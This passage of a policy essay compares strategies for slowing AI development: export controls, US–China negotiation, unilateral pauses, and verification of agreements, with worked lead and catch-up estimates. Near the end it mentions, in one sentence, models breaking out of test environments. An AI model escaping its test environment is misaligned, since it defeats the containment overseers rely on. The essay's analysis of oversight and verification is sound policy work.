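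Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judges that serious legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. The response to Mythos fits that view. But the break-in at Hugging Face in July did not persuade the United States or China to accept limits, so persuading them may take a far more damaging incident.

### Whether export controls help or hinder a deal

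Supporters of export controls expect them to give China a reason to negotiate. In the payoff tables, controls lower China's expected payoff from racing. If its payoff from racing alone fell from 4 to 3, China would prefer mutual restraint at any q above zero. But controls also make Washington more confident of winning, and so less interested in a deal. If Beijing expects the controls to continue after it signs, a freeze will look more like a way to keep China behind. Controls are therefore most likely to help bring about an agreement if the agreement would relax them.

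The two governments have bargained over economic restrictions before. China limited rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 the two countries were negotiating over rare earth supplies alongside tariff cuts. The AI talks have so far not covered chip controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September talks left them out, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over them was still open after the November meeting.

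Keeping chip controls separate from AI safety has probably made modest talks easier. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Three days later, Trump and Xi had a warm meeting and discussed AI safety. This suggests that the controls don't stop the two countries from talking. But it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on AI development while the controls remain, because China would have to give up far more under a freeze than it does for an incident channel.

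Any concession on chips has to be valuable to Beijing without helping it cheat. Offering more H200s might not achieve much, since Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to develop their own chips. China would probably value newer chips or chipmaking equipment more, but these would also do more to shorten its breakout time. One compromise would be to sell China better chips only for data centers that both countries can inspect. China would get more computing power, though it could still seize the chips if the agreement collapsed.

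Such an offer will lose value as China's own chips improve. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind," which would give Washington time to negotiate. If CEPA is right that controls can hold China back for only a few years, Washington has a stronger reason to make the offer soon.

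## Which option to try first, and what to do if it fails

A country can slow its own AI research, negotiate with rivals and tighten chip controls in the same year, but each of these affects how well the others work. For example, a pause shrinks the country's lead over rivals, which leaves it less to fall back on if talks fail. As a result, people with broadly similar views of the danger disagree about what to do first.

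| Plan | First | Later | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Pause American AI research | Negotiate a long slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if talks fail | The lead runs out before the talks end |
| Amodei | Evaluators and limits at home | Limits shared among democracies, then talks with China while keeping export controls | Talks with China start too late |
| Scott Alexander | Seek a global pause while careful companies keep developing AI | If there is no global pause, those companies pause together near the most dangerous point | The companies race but never pause |
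| Institute for Progress | Build verification tools and government expertise, and extend the lead | Decide whether to slow the riskiest research | The decision comes too late |

### Pausing before the talks

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would have the US stop first, partly as a signal to Beijing, and then seek either their own Plan A or a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. If the talks failed, they would have the US restart slowly and look for ways to slow China.

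The downside of this order depends on how long the talks last. Suppose they fail after six months. The United States starts 12 points ahead on Epoch's index, and both countries gain 14 points a year at full speed.

| United States during the talks | Frontier advances by | Lead after six months | Pause still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 7 points | 12 points | 10 months |
| Half speed | 3.5 points | 8.5 points | 7 months |
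| Stops | 0 | 5 points | 4 months |

A full stop would leave the United States with four months in reserve, and Chinese negotiators would know it. Continuing at full speed would preserve the full lead, but that is of little use if the next seven points, about the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, include the dangerous ones. The choice therefore depends mostly on how close the danger is.

Six months may also be optimistic. Building the technical checks would take longer, and in the scenario that illustrates Plan A, the two countries don't reach their deal until 2029, long after a pause that began now would have run out.

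Some people fear that a pause would be hard to end. The forum user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that recent progress relies on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would break it, leaving AI to improve only as fast as chips do. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of a very long halt is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace seems right about a pause by one country, since a rival that kept advancing would give that country a strong reason to restart. But lower investment could still be a problem. The United States would need its advantage in chips to recover after a failed negotiation, and that advantage could shrink if companies stopped building data centers during the pause.

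### Starting at home

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His three steps start with domestic evaluators, who could check any later promise to slow down, and end with China. He says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

The plan's main strength is that its early steps are useful even if the later ones fail. Evaluators can catch dangerous behavior whether or not China signs an agreement. The order matters more for the third step, because if the United States ran at half speed for a year before serious talks began, its lead would fall from 12 points to five. Lifland also complains that Amodei's November essay rarely mentions international coordination, as if domestic measures alone could make the risk very small. That is a reasonable bet for someone who thinks a year or two is enough,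 but for someone who thinks safety needs many years, the plan leaves its most important step until last.

### "Against SURA"

Alexander's essay *Against SURA* (October 2026) criticizes people who want careful companies and countries to stop whether or not anyone else does. As Mowshowitz quotes it, these people also think employees worried about alignment should quit, even those who work on safety. Alexander objects that supporters of this view have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

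Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Much of humanity's chance of surviving then comes from the fallback, which he calls Plan C. Plan C needs careful people at the leading companies, so he thinks campaigners who persuade them to leave are damaging it. He also believes such campaigns make a global pause less likely.

The disagreement depends on how much a campaign for a global pause would raise the chance of one, and how much it would weaken the fallback. Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that the risk of disaster is 10% with it and 40% under the fallback. The total risk is then 37%. If a campaign doubles the chance of a pause but weakens the fallback, it reduces the total risk only if the fallback's risk stays below about 44%. The starting figure of 10% is not especially pessimistic. According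 to a column by the company Timewell, the creators of Plan A give their own plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

Nobody has measured how much a resignation helps a global pause or hurts the fallback. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is unlikely, but suspects that moderate calls to stop also help the fallback.

A company could also stop without permanently giving up its place. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the pause doesn't lead others to stop. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is far easier than writing a definition that fits everyone. The proposal answers Alexander's complaint that people who want to stop have no plan for what to do if the race continues.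 Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

The fallback has a more serious weakness. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), describes it in four steps.

1. Careful companies race to widen their lead over careless ones.
2. They agree to pause when AI is about to become dangerously capable.
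3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it just before the others catch up.

Vitalik, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that until the second step, this is the same as racing to win. Alexander replied that a pause among the most safety-minded companies is his second choice, after a mutual pause that includes governments. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the reply, in which he accepts that the companies might fail to pause. The AI Futures Project expects that the winner of a race will have little lead and will not slow down alone.

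A joint pause could last about ten months if every leading American company took part, but only weeks or a few months if one stayed out. Alexander's fallback would therefore work much better if Congress had already passed something like Amodei's law.

### Preparing now and deciding later

The Institute for Progress doesn't recommend slowing down yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They instead propose measures that should be worth taking even if automated AI research turns out to be fairly harmless.

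Several of the measures would prepare for an agreement. Fist and colleagues write that no technology for verifying AI agreements is mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. They want the government's testing center, CAISI, to lead a consortium with industry that would pay for test equipment, run prize competitions and build a data center whose activity outsiders can fully verify. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign chips without their owners' cooperation, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

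CAISI would also set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research, defenses against misuse, or serving customers. The Institute for Progress says AI might still improve much faster under this pacing than it does today.

Another of its criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies or countries. Verification tools would meet that criterion, unlike a long pause by one country. Supporters of the other three should find these tools the easiest part of the plan to accept, since a global pause and Amodei's third step both depend on them.

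The government may still be preparing when the time to decide passes. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. METR's simple forecast is later, with more than 99% of research tasks automated by 2032. If 2028 is right and verification takes two years to build, a program started in early 2027 would finish in early 2029, after the research it was meant to help control had been automated. If 2032 is right, the government has time to prepare before it decides.

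### A procedure for choosing

Anyone choosing between these plans needs three estimates.

1. **The slowdown needed, T.** This depends on how low the risk has to be, so decide that first. A range is more honest than a single number.
2. **The catch-up time.** Divide the gap in points by the follower's expected speed, after subtracting any lead that the country insists on keeping. Then repeat the sum with the follower at half speed, in case it depends heavily on copying.
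3. **Whether inspectors would catch cheating before breakout.** Judge this for the last year of the agreement as well as the first, because training gets cheaper.

The third estimate can change a lot over five years. A training run that would take eight years on 1,000 hidden H100s today would take 12 days five years from now if the compute it needs fell threefold a year, or about 13 months if limits on research slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI in large data centers that countries could declare, and estimate that monitoring equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. Monitoring the declared chips would therefore be affordable, but the remaining 1% could be enough for a dangerous project if methods keep improving quickly.

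| Catch-up time compared with T | Inspectors would catch cheating in time | They would not |
|---|---|---|
| Long enough | Restraint alone, with talks in case the estimate is wrong | Restraint alone |
| Short by a few months | Restraint alone, plus steps to slow the follower or a brief agreement | Restraint alone, plus steps to slow the follower |
| Short by years | Agreement | Nothing covers T, so gain what time is available and improve verification |

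**If the United States needs a one-year pause but China would catch up in ten months,** the United States is two months short. With a 12-point lead, it could pause for the whole year if China gained 12 points a year instead of 14. That slowdown of one seventh is plausible if Chinese companies lose access to new American models, so restraint at home makes sense here when combined with better security and action against distillation. Amodei's order fits this case well, although a one-year delay would require far more than his initial waiting periods. An agreement would help, but a two-month shortfall hardly justifies a worldwide inspection system.

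However, the margin is so thin that a small error in measuring the gap could eliminate or double it. If Washington also insisted on staying five points ahead, China would have to slow to half speed for the pause to last a year.

**If five years are needed and verification is good**, an agreement is clearly the better option, because a pause by one country would fall years short even if China's speed halved. Restraint by one country can still be worth starting, because it gains some time and may help the talks. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year should prefer to stop during the negotiations, as the AI Futures Project does. Someone who expects them in three or four years could slow to half speed instead and keep more in reserve.

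Without limits on research, verification that was good in the agreement's first year would probably be poor by the fifth. If the talks failed, the best use of whatever remained of the United States' lead would be to pause at the most dangerous point.

If five years are needed and verification is poor, none of the three options provides enough time. Suppose inspectors could enforce a freeze for two years before cheating became too easy. If both countries complied, the United States would still have its 12-point lead at the end and could pause alone for another ten months. The total would be 34 months, a little more than half of the five years. Widening the lead first might gain about as much time, but American companies would have to keep advancing while the lead grew.

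The sensible course is to combine a short agreement with chip controls and spend heavily on verification. Where that money should go depends on why verification is poor. If inspectors can't tell what registered chips are doing, owners can switch those chips off until inspectors can. If the problem is hidden chips, switching off registered ones doesn't help, and governments need better chip tracking, intelligence and limits on research.

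As in the assurance game, poor verification also matters less to a government that is very afraid of racing. People who think safety needs five years usually think racing is very dangerous, so they should accept weaker checks than people who think one year is enough would. But both governments would have to share that fear, and Trump, for one, does not seem to.

### Signs that a plan is failing

A country that pauses should expect its lead to shrink by more than a point a month, so a shrinking lead alone doesn't mean the pause is failing. The pause is failing if half the lead is gone and researchers are far from halfway through their planned work. For example, they might still be unable to stop models from breaking out of test environments, as OpenAI's did in July. In that case the country should change how it uses the time, or accept that its estimate of T was too low and that it needs an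 agreement. Given the errors in the index, one new Chinese model is not enough to show that the follower has sped up.

Slow talks are hard to interpret, because governments negotiate slowly even when they are sincere, and the inspection equipment isn't ready. A better sign of stalling is that a government buys chips as fast as possible while refusing easy steps that the other side could check, such as exchanging lists of the largest data centers. Washington could stall too. If it negotiated for a year while continuing AI development at full speed, American models would gain 14 points, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt that Washington wanted a limit. Setting a date in advance for a first exchange of data would make stalling by either side easier to spot.

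A wide-lead strategy has failed as a safety measure if nobody ever uses the lead to slow down. Congress could guard against this by writing into law how large a lead triggers a slowdown and how long the slowdown must last. The thresholds that the Institute for Progress proposes need similar legal protection, because a company close to a threshold will have strong reasons to argue for raising it.
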